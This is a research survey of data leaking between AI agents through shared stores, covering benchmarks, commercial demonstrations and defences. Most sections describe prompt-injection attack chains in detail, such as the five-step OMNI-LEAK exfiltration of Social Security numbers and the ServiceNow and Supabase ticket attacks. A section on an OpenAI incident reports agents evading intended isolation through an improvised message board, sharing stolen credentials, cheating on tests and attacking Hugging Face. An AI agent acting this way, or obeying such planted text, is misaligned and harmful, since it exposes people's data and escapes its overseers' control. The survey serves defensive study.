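Ogundoyin and Ikram scored how well 120 pieces of text kept their meaning, and RECONS got 83.5% against 99.3% for redacting everything. They did not measure how RECONS affects task success. They reasonably decline to conclude that redaction is more useful, since deleting a value can leave a fluent sentence without the information the next agent needs.

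The nearest evidence on task success comes from a simpler sanitiser that El Yagoubi and colleagues tested on 120 tasks. It masked every vault field that the channel's policy didn't permit, in both messages and memory writes. Leaks through those channels fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly on tasks where the agents had a legitimate reason to share data. When the researchers banned all sharing of sensitive data in another 50 tasks, success fell to between 35% and 65%. The sanitiser used the vault as its list of secret fields, and an operator would rarely have such a complete list.

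### Credentials that agents save in their notes

Agents also expose passwords and access keys by taking notes. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants such as OpenClaw, which run continuously on a user's computer and keep access to files, credentials and online services. Most of the paper's 406 tasks involve an attacker, but several groups of tasks contain only ordinary requests.

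In 20 of these tasks, the user asks the agent to do something like debug a connection problem or help a new colleague get started, and to save the key findings to memory. The agent reads the project's configuration file, which contains credentials, and these can end up in the saved notes. In a later conversation, the user might ask what the agent found while debugging, and the agent repeats the credentials.

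Another ten tasks extend this to more than one agent. The first agent legitimately reviews the full configuration and writes the results to a shared workspace. A second agent reads the workspace when it starts up and gets the credentials, with no sign that they belonged to a different task. The sequence is the same as in the outage example, and both the write and the read are part of normal work.

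Niu and colleagues planted canary credentials and had a program search for exact copies in places such as replies, outgoing messages, memory and logs. Exact matching avoids the uncertainty of using a model as judge. It would miss a reworded secret, but this matters less for passwords, which are useless unless copied exactly.

The tests covered five models on three assistants. In the wider group of memory and settings tasks, which includes the 20 above, the failure rate ranged from 10% for OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 to 80% for NemoClaw with GPT-5.1-Codex. Two-thirds of the tasks in that group are attacks, so these rates show how much the model matters but not how often an ordinary request leads to a saved password.

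Ten tasks on log files give a clearer figure for ordinary requests. The user asks the agent to review its recent tool calls, and the log holds credentials from earlier work. A score of 1 means no credentials leaked. On SeClaw, an assistant with extra security features, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91. SeClaw's memory checks lowered the average failure rate by only about one percentage point across the three kinds of task they should cover, including the saved credentials.

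### How small chances add up

Even an agent that rarely repeats a secret can expose it over a long job. Call each occasion on which an agent with access to the secret writes to a shared channel a hop, and suppose that each hop repeats the secret with probability *p*. A hop then leaves it out with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* hops leave it out with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one hop repeats it is:

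1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 2% chance at each hop, ten hops give 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and fifty hops give about 64%.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the hops are independent. They may not be, because the same model often handles the same secret under the same instructions at every hop. If one job in fifty leaks at every hop and the rest never leak, each hop has a 2% chance of a leak, and the chance over all ten hops is also 2%. With that 2% chance at each hop, the chance over ten hops is between 2% and 20%, however the hops depend on each other. The independent estimate of 18% is near the top of that range.

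The chance can also vary from hop to hop. Ogundoyin and Ikram followed 970 runs for up to 20 turns and recorded when the protected value first appeared in a message, log, artifact or final output. It appeared in 2.0% of runs on the first turn, so their results can be compared with the formula at *p* = 2%.

| Turns | Runs that had disclosed the value | Formula with *p* = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
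| 3 | 21.3% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 23.0% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 24.9% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 32.1% | 33.2% |

The formula comes close at turn 20 only by coincidence, because most disclosures happened on the second and third turns. The risk depended heavily on what an agent was doing. When one agent asked another to confirm a particular value, the value leaked in 25.9% of such turns, compared with at most 2.7% for any other kind of turn. The researchers scripted the kinds of turn, so the timing partly reflects their script. Still, an operator who measured only the first turn would have badly underestimated the risk of disclosure by the third.

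The formula assumes that the agent at every hop has access to the secret. If each agent sees only what the previous one passed on, the secret reaches the end of the chain only when every agent repeats it, which has probability *p*ⁿ if the hops are independent. With a 50% chance at each of three hops, that is 12.5%. A shared store removes this protection because a single write can expose the secret to every later reader, including an agent that can make egress calls.

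## How often do attackers succeed in moving data between agents?

In controlled tests, success rates range from zero in 3,000 attempts to 100% in some small experiments. Much of the variation comes from how much of the system the attacker controls and what the researchers count as success, although the choice of model also matters.

### One planted text and a privileged user

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) attacked a common commercial design in which a coordinating agent, called the orchestrator, splits a request among specialised agents. Their basic version had a database agent, which turns questions into database queries, and a notification agent, which sends emails. The database held staff records in a public table and a private one that included Social Security numbers.

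The system had access control. The database agent could read the private table only when the person asking had the right to see it. For anyone else, the agent could not even tell that the table existed, so an attacker without that right gained nothing by asking directly. Instead, the attacker put text into the public table and waited:

1. A privileged user asks an ordinary question, such as which department someone works in.
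2. The database agent looks up the answer in the public table and reads the planted text.
3. It follows the text and fetches the Social Security numbers, which this user is allowed to see.
4. It hands the numbers to the orchestrator with a request to email them.
5. The orchestrator passes the job to the notification agent, which sends the numbers to the attacker.

The access control worked as intended at step 3, since the user had the rights it checked for. The attacker used someone else's authority, as in Hardy's confused deputy problem. A demonstration on ServiceNow's business software exploited a similar weakness.

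Naik and colleagues wrote two versions of each of ten planted texts, one for an attacker who knows the layout of the private table and one for an attacker who does not. They tested each version with five user questions and three database sizes, repeating every combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a success only if the exact numbers reached the attacker's address, so a run in which an agent sent them to the wrong address counted as a failure.

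| Model | Questions per successful attack, layout known | Questions per successful attack, layout unknown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, no successes with the others | No successes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No successes | No successes |

The ranges cover the three database sizes, which made no consistent difference. Hiding the layout helped, but not by much for the weaker models.

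A low success rate can still matter if people ask many questions. Naik and colleagues estimate that a rate of one in 500 could expose the data of a 100-person company within five days. This assumes that each person has access to the private table and asks one question a day, and that every question brings up the planted text. Even then, if the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in 500 questions is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%.

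### A model that refused to email the data but copied it

Claude Sonnet 4's clean record applies only to email. Two other versions of the test had no notification agent, and the attacker planted text telling the database agent to copy the private data into the public table. When the attacker knew the layout, Claude Sonnet 4 did this about once in every 9 to 15 questions. When the attacker didn't know the layout, the model never did this as a single agent, and did it once in every 78 to 500 questions under an orchestrator. o4-mini, the other model that had looked safe, also leaked data far more often by this route than by email.

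The planted texts were nearly identical in both tests. Naik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained the model to spot phishing, and that a suspicious email address revealed the attack, but they did not test this. The copying result matters more for shared stores because the attacker can presumably read the public table directly. An operator who tested only outgoing email would have concluded that the model was safe.

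With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini running the specialised agents, the email attack succeeded once in every 6 to 16 questions. With the roles reversed, it never succeeded in four of the six configurations, and in the other two it succeeded once in 84 questions and once in 250. According to Naik and colleagues, GPT-4.1-mini reworded the planted text when it reported back, which hid its purpose from the orchestrator. A cautious orchestrator therefore gives little protection if a less cautious model reads the untrusted source first.

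### Which model writes to shared memory

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, found something similar for shared memory. In their relay test, one agent reads a webpage containing planted instructions and saves a summary to memory. A second agent reads the summary and sends a report. The planted text contains a canary, so the researchers could check whether it reached the first agent, the memory, the second agent and an outgoing call. Checking each stage shows where an attack stops, which a success rate alone does not.

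The first agent read the canary in every run. When Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran both agents, the canary was never written to memory in 40 runs, so the second agent never saw it. GPT-5-mini wrote it to memory in 3 of 20 runs. With GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek Chat v3, the canary reached the outgoing call in every run.

Wang and Zhang then planted the text in a PDF and paired different models as writer and reader. Claude Haiku 4.5 again kept the canary out of memory when it was the writer. But when it read a memory that GPT-4o-mini had written, it passed the canary on in two of three runs. Three runs are far too few to establish a rate (the 95% confidence interval is 21% to 94%), and Wang and Zhang present this part as a pilot. They conclude that operators should take particular care in choosing the model that writes to shared memory. The advice seems sound, since it fits the results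 from the mixed teams in OMNI-LEAK and from the 40 relay runs.

But the canary marks the attacker's instructions, so it doesn't show whether the operator's secrets leaked. A model can leave a planted instruction out of its summary and still include a customer's diagnosis, as the attack-free runs in AgentLeak suggest. A model that leaves out planted instructions helps keep untrusted content out of the shared store, but data from sensitive sources needs a separate check.

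The same model can also resist an attack through one route and fail to resist it through another, so testing only one route can be badly misleading. DeepSeek carried out the planted instructions in none of the 24 runs where the researchers had put them in memory beforehand, but in all eight runs where they arrived in the result of a tool call.

### How the team's layout changes the result

In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) study an attacker that is already part of the team. Their test, MAMA (Multi-Agent Memory Attack), gives one agent a private document, such as an adoption certificate, containing invented personal details. All the agents work on a general question that doesn't require those details, but the attacker is instructed to get the information in the other agents' private memories. The agents exchange messages for up to ten rounds, and each sees only messages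 from agents it is directly linked to.

The dataset contains 25 questions and 104 personal details. The leak rate is the share of those details that can be recovered from the attacker's final message. Exact matching is applied first, and then a language-model judge checks for details a reader could infer. A rate of 25% means the attacker got a quarter of the details, not that a quarter of the attacks succeeded.

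Liu and colleagues compared six layouts for teams of four to six agents. In six-agent teams running Llama-3.1-70B, the attacker got 25.3% of the details when every agent was linked to every other, and 13.0% when the agents formed a chain. The difference was smaller with DeepSeek-V3.1, at 18.7% and 11.5%. GPT-4o leaked much less, at 4.5% and 2.2%. The pattern mostly disappears with GPT-4o-mini. Among its six-agent teams, the tree layout leaked most, though its 5.3% was not far above the rest. The tree is one of the layouts that Liu and colleagues recommend.

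Layout seems to matter mostly because it changes the distance between the attacker and the agent with the private document. The table groups Liu and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-70B by that distance, measured in links. It covers six-agent teams in every layout except the tree.

| Links between attacker and target | Share of details extracted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% to 31% |
| 2 | 7% to 16% |
| 3 | 4% to 6% |
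| 4 | 2% to 4% |
| 5 | 1% |

Neighbours in a chain leaked 22% to 28%, about the same as agents in a fully connected team. A chain has a lower average because most of its agents are further apart, but it doesn't protect an agent next to the attacker.

Leaks rose sharply over the first two or three rounds and levelled off by the third or fourth, so a monitor that can raise an alarm only after a long conversation would probably be too late. Ogundoyin and Ikram's attack-free runs also disclosed most of their data early, though their script partly determined the timing.

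Leak rates also depended on the type of data. Dates, times and places leaked most often, names rarely, and Social Security and card numbers hardly ever. But in OMNI-LEAK, the planted texts did extract Social Security numbers, so the low rate here may reflect this attacker's approach more than how well models protect such numbers.

One weakness of MAMA is that the same model plays the attacker and the target. In pilot runs, attacker agents often refused when openly told to steal data, so the main test presented the information as something they needed for the task. A low success rate could still reflect a model's reluctance to attack rather than its ability to protect its memory.

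The 2025 version of *Topology Matters* covered only Llama and DeepSeek and counted only exact matches. Adding the judge barely changed the figures (from 29.3% to 29.7% for Llama in a fully connected team of four), which suggests that the attacker obtained most of the leaked details word for word. Adding the two GPT models made more difference, because the 2025 version stated that the ranking of layouts was the same for any model, while the final version says it can vary where leak rates are low.

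MAMA's agents pass messages and have no shared store. If they all read from the same workspace, a sparse layout would probably lose much of its benefit, just as distance gave no protection in Ogundoyin and Ikram's LangGraph runs.

### Artifacts that outlast the session

*Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (Liao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies of lasting files. A skill is a package of instructions, code and other files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Each test has two sessions. In the first, the agent uses one skill and saves an artifact, such as a summary or a database. The software then wipes the conversation, and in the second session the agent uses another skill to continue the work from the artifact. The same model runs both sessions, but they behave much like two agents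 with a shared store.

The attacker has altered both skills but cannot touch the files between sessions or change what the user asks for. Liao and colleagues built 270 attacks from 30 business scenarios, with 90 in each of three categories. In *instruction propagation*, the artifact carries an instruction that the later session follows. In *evidence poisoning*, it carries false information that the later session takes as fact. In *data boundary violation*, the category closest to the leaks this report covers, it carries data that the later task has no authority to use.

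In one example, the user asks the agent to import records from a public folder into a database. The altered skill's script also collects records from an adjacent private folder. In the next session, the user asks for a package of material for a contractor, and the second skill contains an instruction to include every record in the database. No permission check fails because the agent has technical access to both folders, but the user did not authorize it to give the private records to a contractor.

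Liao and colleagues report two success rates. The first counts every run in which the intended violation happens, by any route. The second counts only complete chains, in which the agent uses both skills in separate sessions, the artifact links them, and the violation doesn't happen in the first session.

| Category | Violation happened | Complete chain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction propagation | 66.3% | 49.5% |
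| Data boundary violation | 59.5% | 40.0% |
| Evidence poisoning | 68.3% | 61.0% |
| All attacks | 64.7% | 50.2% |

The gap is widest for data boundary violations. About a third of the successful ones did not follow the full chain, so an operator who watched only the handover between sessions could miss them. The other two-thirds did follow it, and wiping the conversation did not stop them.

In 53% of all runs, the agent completed both of the user's tasks and also carried out the attack, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would have missed it. Attacks that started in a skill's code completed the chain more often (59.0%) than attacks that started in its written instructions (44.4%). Liao and colleagues suggest this may be because code can put the extra data into an artifact without the model having to agree to an odd request.

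Across the seven models, the rate for any violation ranged from 46.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 77.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Haiku also completed the user's tasks least often, at 57.4%, and an agent that gets stuck has fewer chances to leak data. These high rates reflect a test in which the attacker controls the skills at both ends and nobody approves the agent's tool calls. Each model faced each attack only once, and GPT-5.4, one of the tested models, judged the results.

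### A reviewer before each action

Liao and colleagues also built a defence, SkillRelayGuard, which works at three points:

- When a session ends, it records which skills influenced each artifact and the evidence for this, in a place the agent cannot write to.
- When a later session reads the artifact, it adds that history to the agent's context, with a note that nothing in the artifact can extend what the user authorised.
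- Before the agent acts through a monitored interface, a separate model compares the action with the user's request and the original material, then gives advice. The agent may overrule it.

They tested it with three of the models on the same 270 attacks. The rate for any violation fell from 69.5% to 10.9%, and the rate for complete chains from 54.8% to 10.0%. The agents also completed more of the user's tasks, 87.5% compared with 79.6% before, perhaps because some of the attacks had interfered with them.

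A further test with GPT-5.3-Codex measured the two parts separately. Showing the agent an artifact's history lowered the violation rate only from 77.4% to 73.3%. The review alone, which could still consult the history, lowered it to 25.9%, and the two together lowered it to 17.4%. Telling a model where data came from evidently does little unless something also checks what the model does with it.

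The defence took up 4.3% of the tokens and 40.2% of the running time. Every test case contained an attack, so the results do not include a false-alarm rate for ordinary work. The attacker also could not adapt to the reviewer, which a determined attacker would try to do.

### Tool servers that share one context

A shared context can also serve as the store. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which separate servers each offer a set of tools. An agent might use one server for banking and another for weather. The servers are not directly connected, but their tool descriptions and results all enter the same context window.

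*Lateral Data Exfiltration in MCP*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tests an attack in which an attacker controls one server and adds a supposed logging tool. Over 360 interactions, the agent called that tool on its own 90.7% of the time, and the compromised server captured all banking operations that went through other servers. The paper calls this the weakest-link property, meaning that the data an agent can reach is only as confidential as its least secure server allows.

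*Trivial Trojans* (2025) had already demonstrated the route with a malicious weather server that could not query the bank itself but could instruct the agent to do so. The Claude Desktop app used in the demonstration asked the user to approve each tool call. MCP's documentation recommends such prompts, but the protocol does not enforce them, so another app could make the calls without asking. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four popular open-source assistants, including OpenClaw, and found that all four put trusted and untrusted data into a single context.

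### What counts as success

The headline rates measure different events, so ranking the attacks by them would be a mistake.

| Study | What the attacker controls | What counts as success | Where the data ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naik and colleagues | Text in a public table | The exact numbers reach the attacker's address | Outside the system |
| Wang and Zhang | Content that an agent reads | The canary appears in an outgoing call | Outside, but the test tracks the attacker's own marker |
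| Liu and colleagues | One agent in the team | Each personal detail recoverable from the attacker's final message | With another agent |
| Liao and colleagues | Two skills | The intended violation happens, or happens through the full chain | Varies; about a third of the cases are disclosures |
| *Lateral Data Exfiltration in MCP* | One tool server | The agent calls the logging tool | With the compromised server |

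OMNI-LEAK uses the strictest measure of success and assumes one of the weakest attackers, so its successes are the most worrying for an operator whose customers or junior staff can add text to a database. A skill attack has a higher success rate, but the attacker first has to get two altered packages installed.

None of these rates describes the models on sale in October 2026. Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, the five models in OMNI-LEAK date from 2025, and the makers of all seven models in Liao and colleagues' test have since released newer ones. Every model in that test faced the same attacks, which allows a limited comparison across releases. Gemini 3.7 Flash committed the intended violation in 59.3% of runs, down from 75.9% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and GPT-5.4 did so in 70.4%, down from 77.4% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

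## What has happened in deployed systems?

The best-documented cases are one incident that harmed a company and three flaws that researchers demonstrated in commercial products. In the incident, AI agents at OpenAI passed stolen credentials to each other through a shared store and used them against Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Each demonstration lacks at least one step of the outage example, in which one agent saves confidential data and another sends it out.

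| Case | Writer | Shared store | Reader | Exit | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (real incident) | Agents that had obtained credentials | A software repository that agents turned into a message board | Other agents | Requests to outside services that used the credentials | Any account of OpenAI's own data leaving through the board |
| ServiceNow (demonstration) | An agent that manages records | The ticket table | The attacker | The attacker's own ticket | A second agent that carries the secret out |
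| Supabase (demonstration) | A coding agent | A table of support tickets | The attacker | The ticket | A second agent |
| Claude Code (demonstration) | Code in a software package | The agent's memory files | Later sessions | None | A secret, and a way out for it |

### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests in a research environment without the safeguards it uses in its products, so this was not a deployed system in the usual sense. However, the agents affected Hugging Face's production systems.

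Between July 8 and 13, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These findings come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined the agents' messages and reasoning over six days at OpenAI. Two of the investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research.

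The board was inside a repository that the agents installed software packages from. The access an agent needed to install a package was enough to leave a message there. An operator drawing a graph of this system would probably have listed the repository as a source of software and missed that agents could also write to it.

The agents used the board to share secrets. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset on July 10 and posted them for the others. The next day, agents posted a credential from Hugging Face's production systems, and an agent in a separate test run then used it. Another agent took a credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

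Hugging Face's credentials therefore left OpenAI's environment by this route, because logging in with a credential sends it out. They mostly went back to the company that had issued them, so this was more misuse than disclosure. Neither report describes OpenAI's own confidential data leaving through the board. One OpenAI secret, a key for signing access tokens, reached an external site, but agents took it from the repository server itself. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

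Wijk and colleagues add that agents shared private Hugging Face database records and code on the board. From Hugging Face's point of view, that data had leaked before it reached the board.

Agents also used shared stores outside OpenAI. They uploaded output from Hugging Face's servers to a public dataset, and an agent in a separate run read four of those files without accessing the servers directly. Anyone could open the dataset, so the upload was an egress call. Agents encrypted some of the other material they posted publicly, which may have kept outsiders from reading it.

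On July 19, agents running a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI had already replaced the repository once, on July 6, which erased an earlier board. Agents began building the new board two days later.

The agents in this case were looking for ways to cheat on their tests, and no outsider had planted instructions. Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the total, but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that serious unauthorised communication, such as sharing unintended data with other agents, rose sharply during the run.

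### ServiceNow's cooperating agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle internal requests and technical problems. Its Now Assist agents can find and recruit each other when one can't finish a task alone. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed that someone with very limited access could exploit this feature.

Costello set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One categorised incident tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He also created a user who could create tickets but not read other people's. As that user, he put instructions in the description of a new ticket. When the administrator asked for help with the ticket, the first agent recruited the second, which copied text from a protected ticket into the new one, where the user could read it.

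The agents had the administrator's rights because Now Assist agents run by default with the privileges of whoever starts the conversation. As in OMNI-LEAK, access control restricted the attacker's own account but did not stop the attacker from using a privileged user's rights through the agents. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was enabled throughout the attack.

This was a real cross-agent attack, but the first agent passed the second an instruction, not the secret itself. The second agent both read the secret and wrote it where the attacker could see it. Costello also sent data out by email from a test system, but he doesn't say which agents handled the data.

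ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation to explain this. The Hacker News (2025) quotes him as calling it "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". Three defaults contributed: the available models supported recruitment, agents on the same channel automatically joined the same team, and each agent could be recruited once an administrator published it.

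Those defaults aren't enough on their own. Costello says the attack works only if the agents' tools run without a person approving each action, and he recommends supervision for any tool that can change records or send email. He also suggests putting agents with different jobs in separate teams, which removes some of the paths between them. Both recommendations seem sound, even though AppOmni sells a product for monitoring such agents. ServiceNow regards the behaviour as correct, so customers have to make these changes themselves rather than wait for a patch.

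### A ticket table as entry and exit

A demonstration on Supabase, a database service, used a ticket in much the same way but needed only one agent. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the scenario, which came from General Analysis. A developer asks the coding tool Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor reaches the database through an MCP server with elevated access, and one customer's ticket contains instructions for the agent.

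Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) confirms that text planted in a ticket directed the agent to fetch private data and write it back to a field that the attacker could see. The ticket table was both the source of the untrusted text and the place where the data leaked, so the attacker needed no email address or outside website to receive the data.

Supabase disputes part of how others described the flaw. It says MCP does not bypass row-level security, the database rules that decide which rows each user may see. Willison says Cursor's access in this scenario bypasses all of those rules. The two accounts are compatible because Supabase acknowledges that the server had higher privileges in this case, so the database applied its rules correctly, but they did not restrict the account the server used.

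The company had tried wrapping query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and had experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. It says these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. It mainly advises keeping agents away from production data, and it also offers a read-only mode. In that mode, the agent couldn't have written to the ticket, but an agent with another way to send data out could still leak what it read.

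In September 2025, Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. This does not rule out leaks that customers did not notice or did not report.

### Claude Code's memory files

Claude Code keeps notes about a user's projects in memory files that later sessions read. Cisco researchers found a way to corrupt these notes and called it MemoryTrap. The name appears in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*.

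In Cisco's test, a user asked Claude Code to set up a software project and approved the installation of its packages. One package contained code that overwrote the memory files of every project on the computer. In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of a memory file into the system prompt, the instructions that the model gives particular weight. Later sessions followed the planted text, even in unrelated projects and after a restart.

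The researchers then asked the agent where to store an access key. It recommended putting the key in a source file that the user would commit to the code repository, and gave no security warning. Following this advice would expose the key to everyone who could read the repository. Cisco did not test that step, so the test shows a shared store carrying bad instructions from one session to another, but not data being exfiltrated. A script, not an agent, wrote the instructions to the store.

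In Claude Code 2.1.50, Anthropic stopped putting user memories into the system prompt. Cisco says this greatly reduces the problem. A script can still alter the files, because Anthropic deliberately allows programs that run as the user to change settings and memories. Anthropic also considers users responsible for checking the packages they install. This is a common security boundary, but it demands a lot of users when the agent proposes the installation and they only click to approve it.

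### What practitioners report

Some claims go further than the published tests. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with Cisco's Idan Habler, describes one poisoned memory object spreading across sessions, users and subagents. Cisco's published test shows spread between sessions and projects on one user's computer. Cisco says insecure practices could also reach other team members, but doesn't report this as a result. The wider claim is plausible where several people's agents read the same memory, but it is still a researcher's assessment.

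Security companies' reports of finding passwords or access keys in customers' agent memory deserve similar caution. The companies usually do not name the customers, and they may sell products that find such secrets. Their reports can show that agents save credentials in practice, which Niu and colleagues' tests also suggest, but not how often agents do so or whether anyone misused the credentials.

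Improvised message boards may also be more common than one incident suggests. Wijk and colleagues heard from several researchers that the models involved had been creating such boards since at least May 2026. They also note reports of similar boards in incidents with other companies' agents.

### Leaks that nobody notices or reports

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of the message board before the attack. By May 26, one of its teams had seen an agent using an earlier board. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert traced unusual traffic to a test whose agents were exchanging messages through the repository, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. When heavy use brought the repository down in early July, the leaders of incident response were still unaware of the board's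 significance.

OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it. The two companies shared information and found that credentials in the agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken. A leak with no outside victim to report it could easily go unnoticed for longer.

Even a well-resourced investigation can leave gaps. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board, and they relied heavily on AI agents to review them because there were too many for people to read. The scope of their investigation did not include the extent of the security compromise or whether agents used the same board to attack anyone else. Most companies will have fewer records and less reason to publish them. A company that does disclose a leak may describe it as an ordinary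 misconfiguration without mentioning the agents' involvement.

For these reasons, nobody can work out from public cases how often such leaks happen. The record also leans towards dramatic events, since all four cases involve an attacker or agents that were breaking their rules. None is a careless leak like the one in the outage example. Agents often overshared in AgentLeak's attack-free runs, so the absence of public cases is weak evidence that careless leaks are rare.

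## Why do permissions, filters and single-step checks miss the flow?

Most security checks examine one agent, one message or one action, but a leak between agents depends on a combination of actions. In the outage example, the records agent saves customers' names and email addresses in notes.txt, and the publishing agent attaches that file to a post on an outside firm's status page. Each of the usual checks can stop some leaks, but most would miss this one.

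### The usual checks on the outage team

Per-agent permissions allow every step of this leak. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies the composition principle to single actions: a series of allowed actions can still break a policy that covers the whole series. Permissions would still stop the publishing agent from opening the database directly and the records agent from contacting an outside site. Without them, either agent could leak the data alone.

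A filter on the final output examines the answer the team gives to whoever requested the work. Here that answer might be that the status page is up to date and forty accounts are affected, which contains nothing confidential. The customer details had already left in a tool call. Many runs in El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests also had a clean final output and a leak elsewhere. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a correct answer does not show whether the tool calls were justified or how memory shaped the agent's decisions. The filter is still useful against an agent that repeats customer details to an employee who has no right to them.

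Pattern matching at egress does better in this case. Email addresses have a recognisable format, so a program that scans outgoing calls would probably stop the post. But suppose the publishing agent writes that the outage has hit a dental practice and the two schools next to it, instead of attaching the file. Local readers could identify all three customers, and no pattern would match. Searches for canaries and recognisable formats missed most of the leaks in El Yagoubi and colleagues' calibration for the same reason. The scan can also block a harmless post that gives the company's own support email address. It works best on access keys and card numbers, which have a fixed format and usually have to be copied exactly.

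An operator can also have a program or a second model judge each action as the agent proposes it. If the judge considers only the current call, the post looks like the one the publishing agent makes during every outage. The judge misses that the agent has just read a file that another agent filled with data from the customer database. It can still block actions that would be wrong at any time, such as deleting the database or sending a file to an unknown address.

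Checking what agents write to the shared store has a similar weakness. *MemPoison* (Gao et al., 2026) found that such checks accept records that look harmless but cause harm later, when they are combined with other records or when something triggers them. The study covered records planted by attackers, but confidential facts can combine in the same way. One note might record that account 4471 lost service at nine o'clock, and another, left over from a billing task, that account 4471 belongs to a fertility clinic. Neither note alone reveals that the clinic lost service, but an agent that retrieves both can infer this and publish it.

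### Explicit, implicit and delayed flows

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) divides flows into three classes, each of which requires different evidence to detect. The paper tracks untrusted content, so it defines a source as a tool whose result an attacker may have influenced. The same classes apply to confidential data.

| Class | Definition | Example from Cai and colleagues | Example from the outage team |
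|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Some of what the agent read reappears in the call to the sink, word for word or reworded | An agent rewrites a confidential patient note in its own words and puts it in a research memo | The post describes the affected customers without naming them |
| Implicit | What the agent read changes whether or how it calls a sink, but none of the content appears in the call | A planted search result makes an agent send its findings to an outside address instead of running code | The agent posts updates more often when a hospital is affected |
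| Delayed | The read and the call to the sink happen in different sessions, or the data passes through lasting memory in between | An agent saves a revenue forecast, and a session three days later puts it in a report | The agent posts the contents of notes.txt weeks after the outage |

Cai and colleagues define implicit flows with a thought experiment that takes the record of a run and replaces the text the agent read with something neutral. If the agent would then not have called the sink, or would have called it with different arguments, the original text influenced the call. The flow is implicit if the text influenced the call but none of it appears in the call.

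A search for copied text could have found the connection in the paper's example, because the outside address in the planted search result also appears in the call. The hospital example is a clearer case of a flow that such a search could miss, because an update posted after ten minutes might read exactly like one posted after an hour.

Searching for shared content cannot find this kind of implicit flow. Wang and colleagues make a related distinction between evidence that supports a conclusion and events that influenced it. For instance, a false memory can cause an action without supporting anything.

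The delayed class overlaps with the explicit and implicit classes because it describes when data moves rather than how. A forecast that an agent saved on Monday can reappear in Thursday's report or only affect the agent's decisions. Cai and colleagues' detector, NeuroTaint, therefore reports a delayed flow only if it also finds explicit or implicit evidence.

The delay mainly makes that evidence harder to connect. Monday's log ends with an ordinary write to memory, and Thursday's begins with an ordinary lookup. Unless the software saved the forecast's source with its text, nothing in Thursday's log links the report to the document the agent read on Monday.

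Explicit flows are probably the most damaging for confidential data, because leaking a customer list in bulk means sending out its contents. Implicit flows usually reveal only a little at a time, such as whether a hospital is affected. But they matter a great deal in attacks, because planted text can influence which action an agent chooses without reappearing in the call, and that action may then send customer data out explicitly.

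### Why one run cannot settle the question

Computer science has a definition of information flow that covers all three classes. In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Goguen and Meseguer introduced noninterference, which holds between two groups of users if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. For a secret, this means that changing only the secret must never change what an outsider observes. If *O*(*p*, *s*) is what the outsider observes when the public inputs are *p* and the secret is *s*, the requirement is:

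*O*(*p*, *s*) = *O*(*p*, *s*′) for every *p* and every pair of secrets *s* and *s*′

In the outage example, the secret is the content of the customer database, the public inputs include the time of the outage, and the outsider is the firm that hosts the status page. To apply the definition, an operator would have to run the team twice with different customers in the database and everything else the same, then compare the posts.

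Language models choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even with the same database. The probabilistic version of noninterference therefore compares how likely each possible observation *o* is:

Pr(*o* | *p*, *s*) = Pr(*o* | *p*, *s*′)
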